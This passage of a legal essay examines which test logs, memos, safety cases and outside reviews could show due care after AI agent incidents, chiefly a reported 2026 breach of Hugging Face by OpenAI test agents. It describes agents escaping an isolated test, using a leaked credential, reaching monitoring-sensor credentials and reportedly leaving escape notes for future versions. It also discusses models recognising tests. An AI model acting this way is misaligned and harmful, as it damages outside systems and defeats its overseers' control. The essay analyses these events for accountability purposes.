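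OpenAI writes in the report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Claimants will probably quote this sentence often. In it, OpenAI admits that the signals existed and that an earlier response was possible, but not that the actual response was careless. A court would judge carelessness by what the staff knew, or should have known, at the time.

### What was in the logs, and what had anyone read?

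A company can have a log for months without knowing what it contains. After the breach, OpenAI counted 198 tasks, out of 898 in the hacking test, that none of its models had ever solved. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

The claimants could argue that OpenAI should have expected agents to look for a way around tasks they couldn't solve, because the earlier failures were in its own test logs and it could have counted them before July. The 93% figure is weaker evidence of foreseeability because it didn't exist until after the breach. The log of an 8 May training run is stronger evidence. In that run, an agent given an accidentally impossible task tried to get past its internet restrictions. If an engineer read the log in May, it is evidence that OpenAI knew about this behavior; otherwise, the dispute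 is over whether a careful developer would have read it.

In one passage of written reasoning that OpenAI published, an agent describes an attack on Hugging Face with a leaked credential as "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that, it would be powerful evidence that the employee knew the access was wrong. A model's reasoning does not establish what a person knew, so it is more useful as proof of what a monitor could have detected.

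OpenAI's technical report supports the claimants on that point, concluding that the guardrails in its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. The company had turned off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. That is a good reason to disable a filter that blocks hacking, but a much weaker reason to do without a monitor that only alerts staff, since such a monitor need not affect the score. The company's engineering records would be needed to determine whether a monitor of this kind was practical at the scale of its testing.

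### Logs that the agents could have altered

Courts usually worry that a company has altered its logs, but here a court would also have to consider whether the agents did. Axios reports that the agents gained access to 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. This doesn't prove that they changed any log, but an expert who finds a gap in the logs should also consider whether an agent caused it.

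Hugging Face's records provide an independent check on OpenAI's logs. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker in its interim technical report, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cites in the states' letter. An expert can compare the times of those actions with OpenAI's logs. An action that appears in only one company's records would need an explanation.

OpenAI says it preserved the compromised server's storage on 5 July, before the Hugging Face breach and before anyone asked. When its staff later rebuilt the server, they cleared the agents' messages from the working system. A court is unlikely to treat this as destruction of evidence, particularly if the saved copy is complete.

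California and OpenAI disagree about how OpenAI learned of the breach of Hugging Face. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says that its monitoring detected suspicious activity on 19 July and that it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. It says that on 20 July OpenAI connected the activity to the breach and informed Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on 16 July, which may have helped OpenAI make the connection even if an OpenAI alarm came first. The 19 July alert and the first messages between the companies should settle the order of events. Either way, OpenAI did not notice until six days after the breach ended, which weakens any claim that it was monitoring its agents closely.

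### The LASST lawsuit and the "autonomous AI" defence

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 September. The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without permission or engage in unfair business practices, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the case without merit.

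LASST alleges a breach of California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. Only the system's owner or lessee can claim compensation under that law, so LASST relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets others sue over unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. LASST says the incident forced it to divert work and resources. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that such a diversion can count as a loss, provided the organisation did not spend the resources merely on preparing the lawsuit. The first records the two sides argue about may therefore be LASST's timesheets.

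The group also cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under that section, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore can't escape liability by proving that no employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

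The section removes one defence, but the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the claim. A defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or rely on other defences. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI could argue that the agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST.

On the remaining word, "knowingly", LASST alleges that the agents themselves knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises this as an allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control.

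The published records show that some employees knew in May that agents had reached the internet, and that others knew in June that agents were misusing an internal server. They do not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. To prove wilful blindness, LASST would want evidence that someone suspected the agents were attacking outsiders and deliberately avoided finding out, such as an email saying "let's not look into this until the run is finished". The on-call advice of 27 June, as far as OpenAI has described it, is not evidence of that.

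### Preservation letters, subpoenas and state claims

In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General and the attorneys general of 14 other states asked OpenAI to keep eleven categories of material. These include records of the breach, earlier incidents, the rules for running tests safely, and any "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about extra safeguards. A tester's written request for more human monitoring, dated before July, could help the states more than the whole log of the attack, because it would show that someone had identified both the danger and a precaution.

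The letter is poor evidence of what OpenAI knew because the attorneys general based it on public reporting, including accounts from unnamed people. For example, they allege that an agent had left notes telling future versions how to free themselves from OpenAI's restrictions, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The notes and system records, if they exist, would show the dates and perhaps who read them. The states also demanded that OpenAI stop running certain hacking tests, but the demand is not a court order.

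Iowa was one of eight states that sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints are identical. Many of the claims resemble earlier ones against the social media company Meta, but Iowa's suit also includes a count about agent testing. Iowa can take the dates for that count from OpenAI's report, but it will still have to show that the testing, or what OpenAI said about it, broke a law that protects people in Iowa.

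Alabama served a subpoena in late August, and California followed in September. Unlike a preservation letter, a subpoena demands that a company hand over its records. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, OpenAI sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". If that is accurate, the state had received almost none of the kinds of records that prove what a company knew, such as internal messages, raw test logs or records of decisions.

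OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. To tell who is right, a court would need the subpoena, the deadlines, any objections OpenAI made and its reasons for each redaction, because the number of pages can't settle the question. An incomplete reply doesn't prove that the missing documents are damaging, although California juries may consider a party's wilful suppression of evidence.

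The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has reportedly demanded documents as well. It usually does this through a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena. The agency can issue one before deciding whether anyone broke the law, so the demand is not evidence that OpenAI did.

### California's claims and the 80 losses of control

In California's complaint, Attorney General Rob Bonta mainly claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models, and that its testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state pleads its facts "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not know them at first hand.

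To prove the deception claim, the state has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew when it said it. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. The alert of 27 June would be strong evidence that this promise was misleading if OpenAI repeated it on 1 July, but little evidence of whether it was honest when made if OpenAI made it only in 2025.

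The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring a sign is the stronger allegation because a company has to know about a sign to ignore it, but can miss one through carelessness. In its report, OpenAI comes close to admitting that it missed signs. To prove that OpenAI ignored signs, the state needs records showing who saw which sign and what they decided.

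The best-known allegation is that OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a company representative said this, the state can probably use the statement as an admission. So far, the public has only the state's account of it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quote replies in which OpenAI neither confirms nor disputes the number.

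Even as an admission, the figure would need explaining, because "loss of control" could mean that an agent visited a forbidden web page or that it took over a company's servers. Lotz cites reports of tens of thousands of possible examples of problematic agent behaviour across the industry, but that number can't be compared with 80 unless both counts use the same definition. The dates of the incidents also affect what they can prove. If 60 of them happened before July, they are strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen another. If nearly all of them happened later, they are evidence about its present controls, which would matter to a court considering an injunction.

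*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other incidents in the complaint, including ones involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The state says that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. Each warning is a dated record by OpenAI, and the recipient may have its own logs. The individual warnings and any matching logs would be better evidence than the total number of organisations warned.

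The fine will also depend on how a court counts violations. California seeks $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 for each defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each person who received a misleading statement, the total could be much larger. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for hundreds of thousands of violations involving misleading marketing. OpenAI's marketing records could therefore affect the fine more than its test logs. The state also wants the company to give up profits and change how it tests.

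OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". It points to its technical report, an independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. The comparison with other laboratories may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal in the industry, but it may also help California, because a problem every major laboratory identified is easier to foresee. It therefore matters when each laboratory identified the problem, and most of the disclosures came after July.

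The outside reviews strengthen OpenAI's account of events. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate its findings, while the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated what the agents did and why, and published their own report. But the reviews do not establish whether the people on duty on 27 June took reasonable care, so they do not necessarily strengthen OpenAI's defence.

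Four nonprofit groups have sued five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over similar incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about AI, such as a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Such statements are fair evidence that the companies take extreme risks seriously, but weak evidence that a company could foresee a particular failure in its test environment. A security alert from the previous fortnight is far better evidence of that.

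### What the EU can ask of model developers

The EU's AI Act addresses such incidents by placing duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which most agents run on. Since August 2025, these companies have had to keep technical documentation of each model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, document adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. A log of a hacking test can be evidence that the provider did the evaluations the Act requires. If the agents escaped, the log can also be evidence that the provider's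 security was inadequate.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how companies can show they meet these duties. Under its safety chapter, signatories promise to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards around the time of release. The report should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge more than the scores. Signatories also promise to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least 10 years after release.

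Under the Code, the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days of the company learning that its model was involved. OpenAI says it made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, so if the Code covers this breach, the report was due by 25 July. The date on that report would be simple to check, but it would be harder to decide whether the late-May or June observations should have triggered a reporting deadline for an earlier incident.

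The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. Breaking a promise in the Code is not by itself a breach, since a company can show compliance in another way. But a signatory that lacks a document it promised to keep will have to explain how it met the legal duty without it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require safeguards, restrict sales of the model or have it withdrawn. It can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach, and for incomplete or misleading answers to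 a formal request, up to the Act's usual maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

OpenAI could argue that a fine for its conduct in July 2026 would be retroactive. The duties already applied then, but the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August, about three weeks after the breach. The Commission could answer that July's records are still relevant to whether the company's security and incident reporting were adequate after that date. Any failure that continued past 2 August would be easier to punish.

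By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. Such questions are neither a formal accusation nor a finding. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Opening them would still come before any decision on whether the companies broke the Act.

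### Does the exemption for research and testing apply?

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to these tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI says the main model behind the breach was an internal prototype that it never intended to release, a description that fits this exclusion well.

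The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI meant to keep them inside an isolated environment, so it can argue that an accident did not turn the experiment into a real-world test. If an accident could do that, a company would not know whether its test was exempt until the test was over.

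The argument for applying the Act starts with Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. Some of those risks arise before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run, and signatories of the Code promised to track serious incidents throughout that lifecycle. If the exemption covered everything before release, a developer could keep its most dangerous model unreleased indefinitely and have no obligations to the AI Office for it.

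Defenders of the exemption can reply that neither guidelines nor a voluntary code can extend the Act. On their reading, a company that later releases a model must show that it assessed the risks from its development, but a company that keeps the model in the laboratory has no such duty. This leaves a large gap in the law, though it is closer to the words of Article 2(8). Even an exempt test must comply with other EU law, such as data protection rules, and with the national criminal laws on hacking that the EU requires.

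OpenAI's position is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident. OpenAI says agents running on it reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data. In their letter, the 15 states distinguish it from the "unreleased" model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market at the time of the test, the exemption for activity before release would not obviously apply to it. Dated release records and the exact version in the test log should show whether it was on the market by then.

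The Commission may not need to settle the dispute before it asks for the logs. A test of an unreleased model can show how a company isolates, monitors and secures the models it sells, especially if the unreleased and released models share infrastructure. The Commission could therefore request the records as information about a released model. OpenAI might then have to hand over the log of an exempt test, even if the Commission could not fine the company for how it ran the test.

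## Which records best show due care?

The best single record of due care is usually a signoff document in which a person with authority gives reasons, refers to the test logs and sets conditions that the company then meets. If OpenAI has a note from 27 June explaining why its staff let the test continue, a court could learn more about the company's care from that note than from the long report it published in August, because staff would have written the note before they had a decision to defend.

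Four questions help to judge any evaluation record offered as proof of care:

- Did someone make it before the harm? After an accident, the writer knows which decision needs defending.
- Can a reader trace it to raw data? An opponent's expert can check a failure rate against the test log, but not the phrase "extensively tested".
- Did its author have the knowledge and authority to decide? A tester may understand a danger without being able to delay the release, while an executive may be able to delay it without having heard of the danger.
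- Did action follow? A company that identifies a risk and does nothing may look worse than one that missed it.

| Record | Before the harm? | Traceable to raw data? | Knowledge and authority? | Did action follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan with fixed thresholds | Yes, if dated before the first run | Only once the results refer back to it | Testers often write it and cannot block a release | The test log shows whether testers followed it |
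| Raw test log | Yes, for tests before release | It is the raw data | It has no human author | It can't show this |
| Reasoned signoff document | Yes | Yes, if it identifies the test runs | Yes, if the right person signs | Depends on whether staff met its conditions |
| Recorded dissent | Usually | Sometimes | Often knowledge without authority | Depends on the reply |
| Waiver | Yes | Yes, if it identifies the failed test | Authority, but not always knowledge | Depends on whether staff met its conditions |
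| Closed list of faults | Yes, for faults closed before release | Yes, if each entry links to a test | Engineers know the faults | Yes, which is its main strength |
| Management-system certificate | Usually | No | The auditor knows the procedures and has no say over the release | Perhaps, if the audit led to changes |
| Outside review | Sometimes | Depends on the reviewer's access | Knowledge without authority | Depends on the company's response |

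### Plans, logs and lists of faults

A test plan is most useful for proving that the company did not choose its pass mark to fit the results. An opponent will probably attack what the plan leaves out, such as computers that copy their folders to a cloud service. The plan is stronger if it includes the reasons for the pass mark and a list of the dangers the company decided not to test.

Raw test logs let the other side's expert recalculate the company's figures, which makes it hard to accuse the company of inventing them. The other side is most likely to argue that nobody read the logs, so the company also needs evidence that someone did, such as dated notes on the failed runs.

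A list of closed faults records each problem the testers found, what the engineers did about it and which later test confirmed the repair. It is the most direct evidence that testing changed the product. An opponent is most likely to challenge what "closed" means, because a fault can be closed without being repaired. If an engineer closed 41 faults on the afternoon before the release and marked 30 of them "won't fix", the list is mainly evidence that someone wanted to clear it.

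### Recorded dissent and waivers

Suppose a tester writes, "Our practice computers are too tidy. I would delay the release until we have tried the agent on real family disks." The company can use this message to show that staff were free to object, but only if someone answered it. Otherwise, the message mainly helps the family. A good answer might be a test on copies of 50 volunteers' disks, or an explanation of why the delay would achieve little.

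The company can overrule an objection and still show due care if the decision-maker saw it and had a sensible reason for rejecting it. Testers disagree with one another, and a court that treated every overruled warning as proof of carelessness would be judging with hindsight.

A waiver shows that the company treated its release rule as binding enough to need a written exception. The family's lawyers would first check whether staff met the waiver's conditions, then ask for all the other waivers. If managers granted 39 of the last 40 requests, the rule was close to a formality. A few well-reasoned refusals would be good evidence that the company applied it.

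### One failure in 30,000 runs

Suppose the company tests version 3 of the file agent more thoroughly. The test plan sets a threshold of at most 1 unrecoverable deletion in 10,000 tasks. The testers choose 30,000 runs because, by the rule of three, that many runs without an unrecoverable deletion would show with 95% confidence that the agent meets the threshold. In one run, the agent deletes a folder that can't be recovered.

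The observed rate is 1 in 30,000, or about 0.33 in 10,000, which is well below the threshold. Because one run failed, the equation for the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p has a second term, the chance of exactly one failure:

(1 − p)^30,000 + 30,000 × p × (1 − p)^29,999 = 0.05

The solution is about 0.000158, or 1.6 in 10,000. The test therefore hasn't shown whether the agent meets the threshold. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the testers would still see one failure or none about 20% of the time.

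A manager could write this memo:

> Version 3.0: 30,000 runs, 1 failure. Passed. Release approved.

Or the manager could write this one:

> Version 3.0 destroyed one folder in 30,000 runs (run 17,204, log attached). The observed rate is 0.33 per 10,000 runs, but the 95% upper bound is 1.6, so we have not shown that the agent meets our threshold of 1 per 10,000. I approve release to 500 households only. Before any permanent deletion, the agent must now name the folders and wait for the user's approval. The testers will repeat all 30,000 runs with this step in place. I will review the results and any complaints on 29 November 2027, and will stop the release earlier if any household permanently loses files.

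"Passed" is defensible if the threshold refers to the observed rate. But the family's expert would point out that the testers chose 30,000 runs to reach 95% confidence and did not reach it. Nothing in the one-line memo shows that the manager noticed.

The longer memo shows that the manager understood the result and reduced the possible harm. If 500 households each give the agent one task a week for 12 weeks, it will carry out 6,000 tasks. At the upper bound, that means about one unrecoverable deletion, even if the confirmation step prevents none. Releasing the agent to 20,000 households for a year could mean about 160.

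The limited release does little to prove that the agent meets the threshold. Even if none of the 6,000 tasks goes wrong, they alone can only put an upper bound of 5 in 10,000 on the failure rate, so the memo also calls for a repeat test. The original runs can't replace the repeat test because they used a version of the agent without the confirmation step.

If the testers continue the original test instead, about 17,440 more clean runs would bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000, but only if they had planned that total length from the start. If they continue only because the result was disappointing, an agent exactly at the threshold has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. The difference is small but grows if they allow further extensions.

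The longer memo also has a weakness, because it proves that the manager knew about the gap and released the agent anyway. The family's lawyers will ask why the company didn't spend $15,000 on the repeat test, at $0.50 a run, before the release. The manager could answer that practice computers can't show whether real users read the list of folders, which would be a much stronger answer than saying that customers were waiting. That limitation is a good reason for a small trial, but the company should then have told the 500 households that they were in one and made sure that they had backups.

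The memo also commits the company to holding a review on 29 November. If nobody holds it and another household loses its photographs in December, the family's lawyers will probably show the jury the longer memo first. They might also check when the manager opened the attached log, because a manager who opened it two minutes before signing would have trouble claiming to have studied it.

Neither memo would be a defence under the Product Liability Directive. In a negligence case, the longer memo is much better evidence of care, as long as staff did what it required.

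### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. To obtain a certificate, a company has an outside auditor check its policies and procedures against the standard. The certificate is most useful if the family alleges that the company had no process for assessing risks or approving releases.

The certificate is much weaker evidence about the file agent. As Janssen points out, an auditor can use the standard to assess how a management system operates, but the standard does not define what a record must contain to support a legal finding. An opponent would also check the certificate's scope, since it might cover the company's Dublin office and not the team that built the agent. The audited procedures can even help the family by showing which steps the company normally takes but omitted this time.

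Williams describes how the New York courts have substituted procedure for evidence about AI tools. Where error rates and independent tests don't exist, the rules call for training, checklists, human review and approval. The court system's technology division approves tools as technologically safe to use, but this doesn't mean they are suitable for any particular legal task. A certificate can cause the same confusion, because it may describe the company's procedures accurately and still give a court almost no evidence of whether the agent deletes photographs.

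### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of oil platforms in British waters have had to write them since the 1990s. The author breaks a main claim into narrower ones and gives the evidence for each, so a reader can see which parts of the argument the main claim depends on most.

The main claim for the file agent might be that it causes no more than 1 unrecoverable deletion in 10,000 tasks. Suppose that tests show it selecting a wrong folder in 1 task in 500, users missing the mistake 1 time in 10, and the Trash failing to save the folder 1 time in 5. If these failures are independent, the rate is:

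1/500 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/25,000

That is 0.4 in 10,000, comfortably within the limit. But a user in a hurry may approve the list without reading it and then immediately empty the Trash. If the Trash saves none of the folders that such users overlook, the rate is 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. The main claim could therefore be false even if all three test results are correct. An opponent should attack the assumption that these failures are independent, which the company may never have tested.

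Anthropic has published similar arguments about catastrophic risks from its models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models (actions contrary to what the developers intended) was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company published the report with an internal review and one by the research group METR.

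The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, each worded more cautiously, with phrases such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share the same weakness. For example, a model that recognised tests could undermine the evidence from both the company's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

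This format is useful to a court because each claim gives the other side something definite to test. Its main danger as evidence of care is that a company may write the argument to justify a release it has already decided on. The date of the safety case helps a court judge whether this happened, as do earlier drafts in which the company changed a claim because the evidence didn't support it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outside evaluators of the most powerful models should focus on safety cases yet. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing new evidence. This objection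 is less serious for the file agent, because testers can count the folders it deletes.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October 2026. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, without the deeper access that Anthropic has since promised to outside evaluators, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR made small changes after feedback from Anthropic, without changing its conclusions.

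Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

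In court, Anthropic could cite the review as an outsider's agreement that the risk was low. That would help in a dispute over how dangerous the models were in July. It is much weaker evidence of due care, because METR attributed the low risk mainly to what the models could not do, and a company can build a model with limited abilities without being careful. METR's reason may also stop applying when the company builds a more capable model.

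A claimant could use the same review to show that Anthropic had received specific criticisms by 20 October. If its monitoring then failed in December, the company could not easily deny having been told about the weakness. Anthropic's best reply would be a dated list of the changes it had made in response. In an American court, the hearsay rule would not exclude the review if the claimant offered it only to prove that Anthropic had been warned. To use the review as proof that its models were safe, Anthropic would normally have to call one of the reviewers as an expert, and the other side would ask why the reviewer had not seen the raw logs.

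The review also concerns catastrophic risks, so it would be poor evidence in a dispute about family photographs, even if the file agent ran on one of the models METR discussed.

An earlier METR review shows how outside criticism can lead to action. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section of Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating research and development did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both the original review and an updated version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to its public report. A court could compare these versions with Anthropic's final text to see what the criticism changed.

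### What access and independence are worth

The value of an outside review depends heavily on what the reviewers saw, so they should list it. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) separated public evidence, such as Anthropic's system card and METR's own measurements, from non-public evidence that Anthropic supplied. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) also listed "noteworthy absences of evidence". Such lists let a court see which conclusions depend on the company's word.

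Deeper access can expose a difference between what a company publishes and what it believes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August report said AI had "not yet" sped up the company's research by a factor of 2. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public wording has the same fault as "passed" in the file agent's memo because it puts an uncertain result on the favourable side of a threshold, though it was not necessarily false.

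METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026, after receiving extensive non-public data. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these reviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove information that could help other AI developers. A judge might let the other side's experts read that evidence under a confidentiality order, so the review could be more useful in court than to the public.

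Preparing logs for an outsider can reveal incidents that an earlier search missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used its own model, Claude, to review the 9.2 million that the first stage had flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

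The scan is good evidence that Anthropic took action and widened its search, but weaker evidence that no fifth incident exists. Even if the four known incidents were a random sample, a scan that detects only about half of such incidents could still find all four. Anthropic could strengthen the evidence by hiding artificial incidents among the transcripts and recording how many the scan finds.

Critics also question METR's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access, and that its social ties to Anthropic would disqualify an accountant from auditing the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

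These are reasonable grounds for cross-examination, but they don't prove that METR softened its conclusions. A reviewer trying to please would be unlikely to write "far from adequate". Still, one harsh review doesn't show whether others went unpublished, and Anthropic's power of veto is a reason to ask. The contract, the funding sources and the drafts before and after the company's comments would be better evidence of independence than the reviewer's reputation.

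Independence and access can also conflict. A court-appointed expert with no ties to the company may arrive a year after the accident, when the old model is gone. A reviewer inside the company can see the logs as staff create them, but may depend on the company's goodwill. Cotra suggests publishing as much of the evidence and method as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Where trade secrets prevent this, a company could at least agree in advance that it may correct factual errors but not veto the conclusions.

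### Records for a deployer who cannot see the tests

A business that uses an agent seldom has access to the provider's test logs. Suppose an accountancy firm lets an agent tidy its shared drive, the agent deletes a client's records, and the client sues the firm for negligence. The firm can't prove how well the provider tested the agent, but it can show how carefully it chose, limited and supervised the agent.

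*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American government agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Under this proposal, courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. The proposal concerns public agencies, but the four headings also suit a private deployer.

To document the agent's purpose, the firm should keep the provider's instructions and a dated note of what staff may use the agent for. If the note limits the agent to temporary files, the firm should also keep a record of the settings that enforced this limit. A written ban on touching client records is poor evidence of care if the agent's settings allowed it to delete them.

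For its evaluation records, the firm should keep the questions it sent to the provider and the answers it received. It can also run its own test on a copy of the shared drive. If 300 tasks produce no unrecoverable deletion, the upper bound on the rate of such deletions is about 1%, far too high to confirm a claim of 1 in 10,000. But the test may reveal a problem with the firm's own folders that the provider could not have found.

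The firm should test its supervisors as well. Williams explains that appropriate reliance on an AI tool depends on how often people accept its correct output and how often they catch its mistakes. The firm could put 50 wrong deletions into the lists that staff approve. If staff catch 35, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% range of roughly 55% to 82%. That would be much better evidence about human oversight than a signed statement that an employee reviews every list. The 15 missed deletions would also give the firm a reason to keep backups.

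For monitoring, the firm needs its own copies of the runtime logs, since the provider may delete them on a different schedule. It should also keep complaints, its reports to the provider and a record of who could stop the agent. If the agent is a high-risk system, Article 26 of the AI Act will require some of this, including monitoring and keeping logs. Janssen cautions that even a well-structured log only helps to show that the firm met these duties. The firm would still have to show that someone looked at the log and acted on it.

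The version history should include the date of every update and permission change, and whether the firm repeated its test afterwards. An update by the provider can make a 300-run test from the month before almost irrelevant.

Courts shouldn't expect a ten-person firm to test an agent as its developer would. Williams criticises the New York rules for passing evaluation to those least able to do it, such as legal aid programmes told to track their own error rates. A small firm's best evidence of care may be that it asked sensible questions and gave the agent little power to do harm. If the provider refused to share any test results, the firm should keep the refusal and a note of why it used the agent anyway. The refusal shows that the firm asked, but the client could use it to argue that the firm should have kept the agent away from the only copy of its records.

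## How could the use of records as evidence distort evaluation?

The longer memo on version 3 of the file agent is good evidence of care, but it is also the document the family's lawyers would most want. The company's own lawyer might conclude that the manager should test more thoroughly next time, or write less. The law article *Operational Agency* (2026) treats risk scores and logs from AI safety tools as open to disclosure, like the internal safety documents that courts have long admitted in product liability cases. Staff who expect an opponent to read every record may change what they test, how they describe the results and whom they tell.

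### Faults a company would rather not find

Suppose the engineers suspect that the file agent destroys folders that a cloud service copies. They put the chance of such a fault at 30%. A test would cost $5,000 and a repair $200,000. If the fault exists and stays in the product, customers will lose data worth $600,000, but the company expects successful claims for only a quarter of that, or $150,000. Releasing the agent with a known fault could also bring heavy punitive damages, so if the company finds the fault, it will have to fix it. Its average costs are:

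Test, and repair if necessary: $5,000 + 0.3 × $200,000 = $65,000

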